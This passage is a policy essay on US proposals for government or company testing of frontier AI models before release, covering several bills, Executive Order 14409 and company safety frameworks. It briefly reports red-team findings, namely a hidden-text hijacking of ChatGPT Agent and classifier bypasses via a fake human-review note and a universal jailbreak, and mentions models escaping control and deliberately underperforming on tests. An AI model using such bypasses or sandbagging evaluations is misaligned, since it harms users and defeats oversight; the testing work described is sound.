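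These thresholds have a practical advantage over a test of the model's abilities, because a company knows from its own accounts whether the rules apply. But they would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply. The contract penalty would deter only companies that want to sell to the government. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, so Anthropic, whose model had prompted the proposal, had much less federal business left to lose. The sums are also modest for the largest developers. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier companies.

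Contracts may be better suited to getting information than to holding back a model. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 29 September that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they protect their models from theft and tampering. According to the Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), suppliers would have to renew the report at least every 90 days and give notice of any acute risk to national security within 72 hours. The bill would not require a test before release.

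In May a coalition of conservative organisations led by the group Humans First wrote to Trump asking for an executive order requiring safety tests on frontier models before developers release them. Humans First's chair, the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, signed the letter along with Stephen Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and dozens of pastors and regional activists. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, they argue that private companies can't police themselves, that some have talked openly of selling their best systems to countries with different values, and that models which could help design biological weapons deserve the same scrutiny as nuclear material and aircraft.

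The two comparisons lead to different policies. Governments control nuclear material by restricting who may possess it. Applied to AI, that would mean regulating a model from the moment it exists, including its use inside the company. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design before passengers fly in it, which is closer to testing a model before release. But they certify it against detailed written standards developed over decades of accidents and engineering. Nobody has comparable standards for frontier models, so someone would have to write them before a government could require tests "like aviation".

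On 16 September twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate. The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They urged Congress to let the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI, to make independent audits compulsory, and to leave states free to go further. They also want more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". That would cover a company's own use of a model, so it comes closer than a release gate to addressing what happened at Hugging Face. A law requiring private auditors, rather than government employees, to check models against government standards would meet their demand.

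The Alliance for Secure AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies were involved in both letters, so the two coalitions are less independent of each other than their politics might suggest. Even so, Bannon and Public Citizen seldom want the same thing from Congress, and a demand with support on both sides is more likely to get 60 votes in the Senate. Some business leaders also favour a veto. The Leadership Now Project, which represents them, published a plan in November that would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, Lau and colleagues reported.

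### An invented model under the American AI Security Act

Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It is the most specific of the proposals for compulsory testing. The Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other designated officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

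Suppose the regulations are in force and a company called Northfield has finished training a covered model, Kestrel, which its engineers have been using to write software for six weeks. MeriTalk describes the duty as applying to release and to deployment after modification, so this internal use probably would not have needed a review, although the regulations might define deployment more broadly.

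**Day 0.** Northfield gives the NSA access to Kestrel, along with information about its training, the results of the company's own safety tests and its deployment plans. In this example, the 30-day evaluation period starts now. The regulations would need to cover what happens if Northfield leaves something out, because a company could otherwise use up the NSA's time by sending its documents late.

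From day 1 to day 21, the NSA tests whether Kestrel could enable a serious cyberattack. When UK AISI ran OpenAI's two Astra models on its hardest simulated network, the median run took about 15 hours for one model and 43 hours for the other. A dozen such runs would take between 8 and 21 days one after another, and the NSA could finish much sooner by running them side by side. The cyber tests should therefore fit into the first month if the agency has a suitable network ready.

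From day 1 to day 30, other testers look at chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They can ask Kestrel hundreds of questions a day, but they probably couldn't run a controlled uplift trial unless they already had participants waiting. On day 26 they find a way of phrasing requests that gets Kestrel to give detailed help with a dangerous chemical.

**On day 30**, the NSA takes the one 30-day extension the bill allows, because it needs more time to find out how widely the technique works.

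On day 44, the NSA recommends that Northfield block the technique and monitor accounts for signs of its use. Under the bill, a developer generally can't deploy a model unless it carries out such recommendations, so they are closer to orders. Northfield finishes retraining its filters on day 53.

On day 54, Northfield releases Kestrel. Ideally the NSA would first check that the repair worked, and a week remains for a retest. If Northfield had finished the repair on day 59, there would have been almost no time for one, and the regulations would have to specify whether the company could release the model anyway.

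If four other developers submitted models in the same month and the NSA had not finished reviewing Kestrel by day 60, the bill would let Northfield deploy the model anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delay and gives officials a strong reason to finish. It also means that a shortage of staff at the NSA could let through the models that are hardest to assess. American merger control works in a similar way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and can generally complete the deal when the waiting period ends, unless officials act. A drug company, by contrast, must wait for approval even if the regulator misses a deadline.

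Even if the NSA meets its 60-day deadline, it could hold up a release for longer, because developers must carry out its recommendations. Suppose it recommends that Northfield remove Kestrel's ability to plan a cyberattack, and nobody knows how to do this without ruining the model as a programming assistant. Northfield could neither comply nor release the model, so the recommendation would amount to an indefinite veto. News accounts of the bill mention no right to challenge a recommendation in court. Some recommendations might also be classified, which would prevent Northfield from telling its customers what it disagreed with.

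How the rules treat updates will determine how often developers go through review. On day 130, Northfield wants to give Kestrel new tools that let it work unsupervised for several days. The tools may make the model much more dangerous even though its weights are the same, so there is a good argument for calling the change substantial. A company that made four substantial changes a year would have a new version under review for 120 to 240 days, though it could presumably keep offering the old one. A narrower definition of "substantial" would save time but encourage developers to describe large changes as small ones.

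The review largely omits two dangers that supporters often raise. It covers cyber threats and weapons but has no separate test of whether a model might escape its developer's control, which alarmed many who signed the September letter. MeriTalk also describes no early access for hospitals, banks or utilities. Gottheimer said in June that developers must share dangerous models with critical infrastructure operators as well as the government. Without early access, the 30- or 60-day review would produce a verdict and some repairs, but the organisations with the most to fear from Kestrel would not get to use it on their own systems.

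### Testing first, or stopping a model once danger appears

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is older than Gottheimer's bill and more experimental. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, about six months before Mythos Preview appeared. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. A developer that did not take part could not lawfully deploy its system and would face a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

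Under Hawley and Blumenthal's plan, a developer has to cooperate with the tests, but its model doesn't have to pass them. According to the U.S. Senate text of the bill, the programme is meant to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later regulation. This is a sensible answer to the objection that nobody yet knows what a passing score should be, since officials would gather results before Congress chose a standard. However, a developer could still release a model that did alarmingly well on the cyber tests. The minimum penalty is also small for the companies concerned. Defying the rules for a month would cost at least $30 million, a tenth of the sales the developer lost to a month's delay in the invented example above.

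The bill is broader than Gottheimer's. Its findings mention labour markets and civil liberties as well as national security, and Congress Docket notes that the sponsors justify the programme on the grounds that AI systems with human-level abilities are approaching. They treat testing as a way for Congress to learn about AI in general, while Gottheimer wants officials to check each model for a few specific dangers. An earlier bill, S. 5616, would have given the job to a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, so the idea of a permanent federal reviewer predates both.

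The third proposal has the most powerful sponsors, though less is known about it than about the others. In September 2026 Reuters reported that three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would also impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model.

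The senators had not agreed how much power the government should have. Stan (2026) wrote in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz spoke of catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If officials can block a model but have no right to test it, they will have to rely on the developer's own results or on intelligence from elsewhere, and the company will find it easier to challenge the block in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, a condition that the September letter's signatories reject.

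Two House bills would let officials stop models without delaying every release. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the technical means to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do either. Accounts of the second bill differ slightly on when the secretary could act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, refers to systems that can cause catastrophic harm, while Crowell & Moring describes a narrower power to act when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, which would mean waiting for an incident.

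| Proposal | Developer's duty | Who could stop a model, and on what ground | Progress by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Give the NSA access before release | The NSA, if the developer has not carried out its recommendations | Referred to two House committees |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Take part in Energy Department tests | No deployment by a developer that fails to take part | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |
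| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | The government, if it judges the model unsafe; the company can go to court | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| FRONTIER Act | Assess safety, report incidents and undergo audits | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Trahan is revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the means to slow or shut down the system | The Homeland Security Secretary, in cases of catastrophic harm | Introduced in July 2026 |

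Gottheimer's bill makes the developer wait while officials look for a problem, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the developer proceed until an official finds an imminent danger. That danger may be difficult to establish for a model that nobody in government has tested. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would make stopping a model even harder. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. An emergency power can be combined with compulsory testing, and would be much more useful with test results to support it. A power to suspend internal use would also cover incidents that a review before release would miss.

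If Congress does not pass these bills before the session ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The Democrats will then control the Senate, so Thune and Cruz will lose the posts that made their draft important. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with her revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Senator Mark Warner, another Democrat, may chair the Intelligence Committee. In July his office published a bill that would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST within 90 days of becoming law (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Gottheimer, who will be in the House majority, said in November that Congress could deal with some of the national security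 and infrastructure issues "off the bat".

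## The case for voluntary government review

Voluntary review already exists. A compulsory testing law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so it may be years away even if Congress is willing. Supporters of voluntary review, chiefly the White House and the agencies that run the tests, argue that companies show testers more and fix faults sooner when they choose to cooperate. They add that voluntary review needs no new law and that American developers, who are racing Chinese rivals, never have to wait for permission.

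Two voluntary schemes are now running. The first is a set of access agreements between the Commerce Department centre and developers, dating from 2024. The second is the framework under Executive Order 14409, which the White House completed in August 2026 and which gives the NSA the central role.

### Why cooperation might get more out of a company

In the opening section of the order, Trump credits the country's lead in AI partly to its refusal to burden developers with regulation, and says the government should improve security by "working collaboratively with the private sector". He also wants the most secure technology deployed quickly so that the country can use it to defend itself. On this view, a slow review harms security as well as sales, because defenders have to wait for better tools.

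The argument that voluntary review gives testers better access rests on incentives. Testers learn a lot from information that a statute probably wouldn't list, such as an engineer's hunch about where a filter is weak or a quick answer to a technical question. If their findings could block a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the company has a reason to send every question through its lawyers and hand over only what the law requires. If the findings can lead only to repairs, the company has more reason to be open, since it would want to learn about flaws before criminals exploit them.

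Aviation offers some support for this. NASA runs a confidential system through which American pilots report their own mistakes, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. Inspectors would never learn of most of these mistakes otherwise. But pilots also need a licence to fly, and the FAA certifies their aircraft. Congress could presumably write a similar testing law that makes participation mandatory and protects what engineers tell the testers.

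The legal argument for voluntary review is stronger, at least for a president acting alone. Just Security noted that the order invokes no existing statute, and argued that Trump could not lawfully have set up a licensing system without relying on one or getting a new act of Congress. Officials can also revise an agreement much faster than Congress can amend a law, which is useful because the hardest cyber test in spring can be too easy by December. But a president can end a voluntary scheme just as fast, and companies can leave it.

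### What the access agreements have produced

The American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. By the end of that year it had published results for one model from each company, both tested jointly with its British counterpart.

The first report, in November, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers examined its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development. American testers tried jailbreaks that were already public, and in most cases the model answered questions it should have refused. In December the institutes reported on o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. It solved 45% of a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the older models, a difference of four challenges. It solved three cryptography challenges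 that no other model in the comparison had solved.

These two reports mainly measured how a new model compared with older ones. They warned that the tests were short and preliminary, and did not describe any fixes the company had made in response.

The testing in 2025 was closer to what supporters of voluntary review have in mind. In July, the American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI reported that September that the testers had found two software flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked them. The testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which hidden text gives the agent instructions its user never wrote. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate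 the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

British testers worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse over the same period and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI had given them prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models that did not refuse requests, and internal policy guidance.

Anthropic published a similar account that month about its classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for dangerous content. Government testers got past an early version by adding a false note saying that a human had already reviewed the request. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not detect them. Anthropic says it patched the first weakness, and that the second led it to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that jailbreak.

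These cases show that voluntary testing can find serious faults and get them fixed quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that it does so better than compulsory testing would. The companies wrote the accounts and chose which findings to include, and no American agency has run compulsory tests for comparison. A company legally required to submit ChatGPT Agent would also have hurried to fix a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' computers. The kind of access OpenAI gave is better evidence for voluntary testing, because a legislator would have struggled to list those materials in advance.

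The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements to match its own instructions to the centre. In May 2026 the centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow classified tests. NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

Outsiders have seen the results of only a small part of this work. The centre had still not resumed publishing in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), although members of Congress had been asking about the halt since August. So the best public evidence for voluntary testing in the United States is more than a year old. The centre may have found and helped to fix worse problems since then, but its supporters can't cite them.

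### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to build two things, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. The first was a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.

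The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

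The 30 days therefore come before the partners' access, and the order sets no length of time between that access and public release. Suppose a developer gives officials a covered model on 1 March. The partners could have it by 31 March, and the developer could release it to the public the next day or in June. The order also sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. A cautious company that waited for that decision before starting the 30 days could lose more than a month.

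Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but developers have no duty to fix any problems officials find. Trump also added a clause under which nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order without contradicting its text. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company could not sue under the order if officials kept a model for 45 days.

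The unsigned draft from May was similar. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences. One was the 90-day limit on government access, which some people in industry had wanted to cut to 14 days. The other was that the draft left the Commerce Secretary off the list of officials to consult.

The shorter period matters because a lead in AI does not last long. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. A 90-day review would take up half to three-quarters of that time, and a 30-day review a sixth to a quarter. Supporters of the order can fairly say that it does American companies little harm, particularly as a developer can keep working on a model while officials examine it. But 30 days is short for some tests, such as an uplift trial with human participants.

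The order avoids that difficulty by covering only cyber capabilities. A model that gave a novice excellent help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, however dangerous it was. The Commerce Department's centre could still examine such a model under its own agreements.

| | Commerce Department agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those that a developer lets the centre test | Those that pass a classified cyber threshold |
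| Dangers | Several, including cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and weak safeguards | Cyberattacks only |
| Time for government testing | No public limit | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Early access for other organisations | None announced | Partners that officials and the developer choose together |

### The framework that the White House finished and kept to itself

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. The official would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the administration said it was also talking to many other companies.

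The next day White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies, which agreed to it (Fortune, 2026). Smaller developers without an invitation were unhappy because they could not see the terms of a scheme they might want to join, or find out whether a model they were building would fall under it.

According to a few leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would keep the models in high-security environments, keep detailed logs of who used them, and include officials from several parts of the administration in the review. These terms would protect the companies as well as the country, because a thief who copied an unreleased model from a government computer would have the company's product, possibly in a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

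The White House also agreed to the companies' request to continue A/B tests during development without government interference, according to a Politico report summarised in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In these tests, a developer shows different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. This exception is reasonable for small changes to a chatbot, but if it also covers a much more capable model, some of the public could be using that model before officials have seen it. Outsiders cannot tell how wide the exception is without the text.

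OpenAI is the clearest known participant. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new Astra model for review. He called the process "productive" and expected close work with the American and British institutes to become more important as models improved. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out that neither the companies nor the government have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that it took place. Altman's remark is useful evidence that a leading company took part willingly, but it doesn't show what the officials found or whether OpenAI changed anything.

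Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against the concentration of executive power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, to obtain the text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's reasons. Allen supports rigorous tests of frontier models but argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress.

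The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director's office found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

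The government did have to supply an index, which is the most informative public document about the framework so far. It lists the framework itself, a seven-page Word file dated 31 July. It also lists a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, which the government identified as the record that covers the scheme's legal authority. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, mostly emails, naming the trusted partners that may use a covered model before its release.

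Those messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The government says it is withholding the messages because the partners come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. This suggests that developers propose some of their own customers and officials decide which to approve.

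The government's main ground for withholding the framework, an exemption for national security, is harder to reconcile with what the White House said in August. The exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified. Yet when Axios asked about the secrecy, the White House official replied that some things are unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified some or all of the text later, or the remark may have been careless. By 4 December there was no sign of a court ruling on the exemptions or of any further disclosure.

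There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. A foreign intelligence service that knew the threshold would learn which abilities American officials fear most, and a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them. It is less clear why the rules on confidentiality, storage and access should also be secret. According to Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

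Secrecy also weakens one of the main arguments for a voluntary scheme, which is that companies keep to its terms because they agreed to them. If a developer withheld a model from review or ignored a serious finding, its customers and competitors would not know, so its reputation would not suffer.

### Who checks the NSA, and who gets the model early

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the most detailed criticism of the order's design. Its main objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake.

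The order is ambiguous on this. The agencies together are to "determine the threshold", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. That could mean the threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both, which is how the federation reads it. Defenders of the order can reply that the director must consult several other officials, and the leaked terms describe a review by more than one office. But these officials all work in the same administration, and most would rely on the NSA's measurements.

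Mistakes in such tests are quite likely. Readers can allow for UK AISI's error in setting up Zero Energy because the institute disclosed it. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark might lead the NSA to treat a harmless model as dangerous or miss a dangerous one, without anyone outside finding out.

The federation proposes to keep the benchmark classified and bring in outside assessors who have clearances. It suggests the federally funded research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already does something similar for cloud computing services, which outside assessors check and agencies authorise. An extra assessor would use up some of a 30-day review,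 but the centres could do much of their work earlier, by checking the benchmark before any company submitted a model. This seems a good answer to the problem, and the scheme could stay voluntary.

The choice of trusted partners raises a different worry. A bank that gets a new model a month before its competitors can fix its own software first, and may learn how to use the model in the rest of its business. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The government has published no criteria for membership, so an organisation that officials turn down can't tell whether it had poor security, was too small to matter or had annoyed someone in the White House.

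If the partners do come from developers' customer lists, the process also favours existing customers, such as large banks and software companies, over organisations such as a rural hospital with no AI contract. A separate clause in the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and this may partly offset the disadvantage. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a water utility could qualify because it runs a water supply. The White House could adopt this proposal without naming any partners.

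Foreign governments also do not know how the framework applies to them. In August it was unclear whether any of them could be trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments, which matters a great deal to UK AISI.

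The scheme has also lost the official who put it into practice. After the midterm elections, the White House replaced National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. No statute underlies the framework, and Davies is largely free to run it differently.

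### Whether a company can really say no

Critics on the American right and left doubt that the scheme is voluntary. *What Should Be Done*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued in June 2026 that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, called the August framework voluntary "in name only".

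When the Commerce Department took action against Fable 5, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that this might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reported that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration. OpenAI objected to government vetting of its customers as a permanent arrangement, but thought that cooperation offered the best route to a wider release.

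Both events came before the August framework, so supporters could argue that it was meant to end the kind of disorder seen in June. A fixed review period and a known procedure would give a company at least some idea of what officials expected, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had in June. This is a fair reply, but the Commerce Department still has its export controls, and a developer that declines a review has to consider whether officials might use them.

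Most companies would probably prefer a planned 30-day review to a ban like the one on Fable 5. Although Fable 5 was unavailable for only 19 days, less than the longest review under the order, Anthropic did not know on 12 June how long the ban would last, and it had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

Government contracts could add to the pressure to take part. According to Campus Technology, the administration has not confirmed whether federal funding or purchasing will depend on joining the framework. Trump's February ban on Anthropic's products showed he was willing to use purchasing power in a dispute with a developer, though that dispute was not about testing. A young company that hopes to sell mainly to the Pentagon has more to lose from such a ban than the largest developers do, and might find it hard to refuse an invitation from the NSA.

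A voluntary scheme can still be useful if companies are under some pressure to take part, and without that pressure a reckless developer could stay away. But pressure removes some of the advantages that supporters claim for voluntary review. A company that submits a model because it fears a ban has the same reasons to be guarded with testers as one that submits because the law requires it. It also lacks the published standard and clear right of appeal that the second company has.

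The framework could also become a first step towards compulsory review. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order rules out licensing but also builds the government benchmark a compulsory system would need to detect when a model has become dangerous. Gottheimer's bill would have the NSA test cyber capabilities, and the agency would already have a benchmark, secure computers and some months of practice, all of which developers are helping to provide by cooperating now.

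## The case for company commitments and outside auditors

A government tester sees a model for a few weeks, usually near the end of its development, while the company that built it has months of results and can examine it at any time. Because of this difference, supporters of the third position would leave the tests and the release date to developers, who publish rules for their own conduct. Private auditors would check whether developers follow those rules.

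Supporters of company commitments and outside audits disagree about how much the law should add. The Trump administration encourages the industry to police itself. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a research body that promotes audits, wants the law to require every frontier developer to undergo them, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic publishes its own rules and has asked Congress to make some of them compulsory for its competitors too.

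### Why leave the tests to the people who built the model

Developers can test at stages that outside reviewers seldom reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate checks for three of them. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes, computing environments closed off from other systems. When staff begin using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors what it does. Last, it adds protections against misuse by customers. A government review timed to the release would miss most of the first two stages.

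A developer may be the only party able to watch a model throughout its development, but this helps only if it watches closely enough to notice problems. OpenAI, for example, was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in.

The second argument is that a company can rewrite its rules in a week, whereas Congress may need years to amend a statute. A defence of this approach published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) accepts that early company rules will be poorly explained and will need correcting. It suggests that critics should worry less about the rigour of the first version and more about how often the company revises it, and whether the company lists its open questions and eventually answers them. Several people told Transformer in 2024, for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that voluntary promises also let policymakers see a possible rule in action before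 writing it into law.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds a reason why a company might keep such promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practice at one company spreads to its rivals through the market. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

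This is one employer's account of its own hiring, and Amodei concedes that commercial pressure also drives companies the other way. Recruits can also reward a company only for practices they know about, so the mechanism might work well for a published policy but can't work for a test that nobody outside the company has heard of.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information will not be enough for the public to judge companies' claims, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. An auditor could see the confidential evidence and tell the public whether the company's claims hold up. Miles Brundage, the lead author, runs AVERI, so he has a professional interest in the idea, but the reasoning is sound. For example, a developer has good reason to hide the details of a working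 jailbreak, even though the public may reasonably want someone outside the company to have seen them.

### From a capability threshold to a required safeguard

In a safety framework, a company names dangerous abilities, decides which test results would indicate that a model has one, and promises specific protections if it does.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many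 well-defended real systems without human help.

OpenAI's staff run the tests and report the results to an internal safety group. The group recommends what to do, senior managers decide, and the board can overrule them.

The company applied the framework to its Astra model in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that several days of internal tests and expert assessments had led the company to conclude the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Reuters reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical, and two days later it began rolling the model out to selected customers.

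So a model can reach the highest level of danger in the framework and still go on sale, provided OpenAI judges its safeguards good enough. That is defensible, since the public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. But the framework gives outsiders little to check that judgement against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, says the sections on safeguards mostly do not specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the document is not much of a commitment.

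Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally worked in a similar way. The first version, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict protections. Anthropic had to have each level's protections in place before its models became dangerous enough to need them. In May 2025, it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological or chemical weapon.

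The current policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to publish regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and the protections against them, and to have outside reviewers examine some of these reports. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, which Anthropic calls targets and says it will publicly grade itself on. The policy presents many of the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

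Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks in the company's chemical and biological weapons filters that did at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. A dated goal with a stated comparison is much easier to check than a promise to be careful. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself, and the goal does not make any release conditional on success.

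Parts of the policy still depend on what a model can do. The *Financial Times* reported in November that Anthropic had activated one part of the policy shortly before its planned stock market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### Three sets of promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their first joint promises to the Biden White House on 21 July 2023, when they signed eight commitments, according to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test new systems before release, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to report publicly on what their systems could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

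Sixteen companies, several from outside the United States, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was the closest the industry had come to a joint promise to stop, although each company set its own level.

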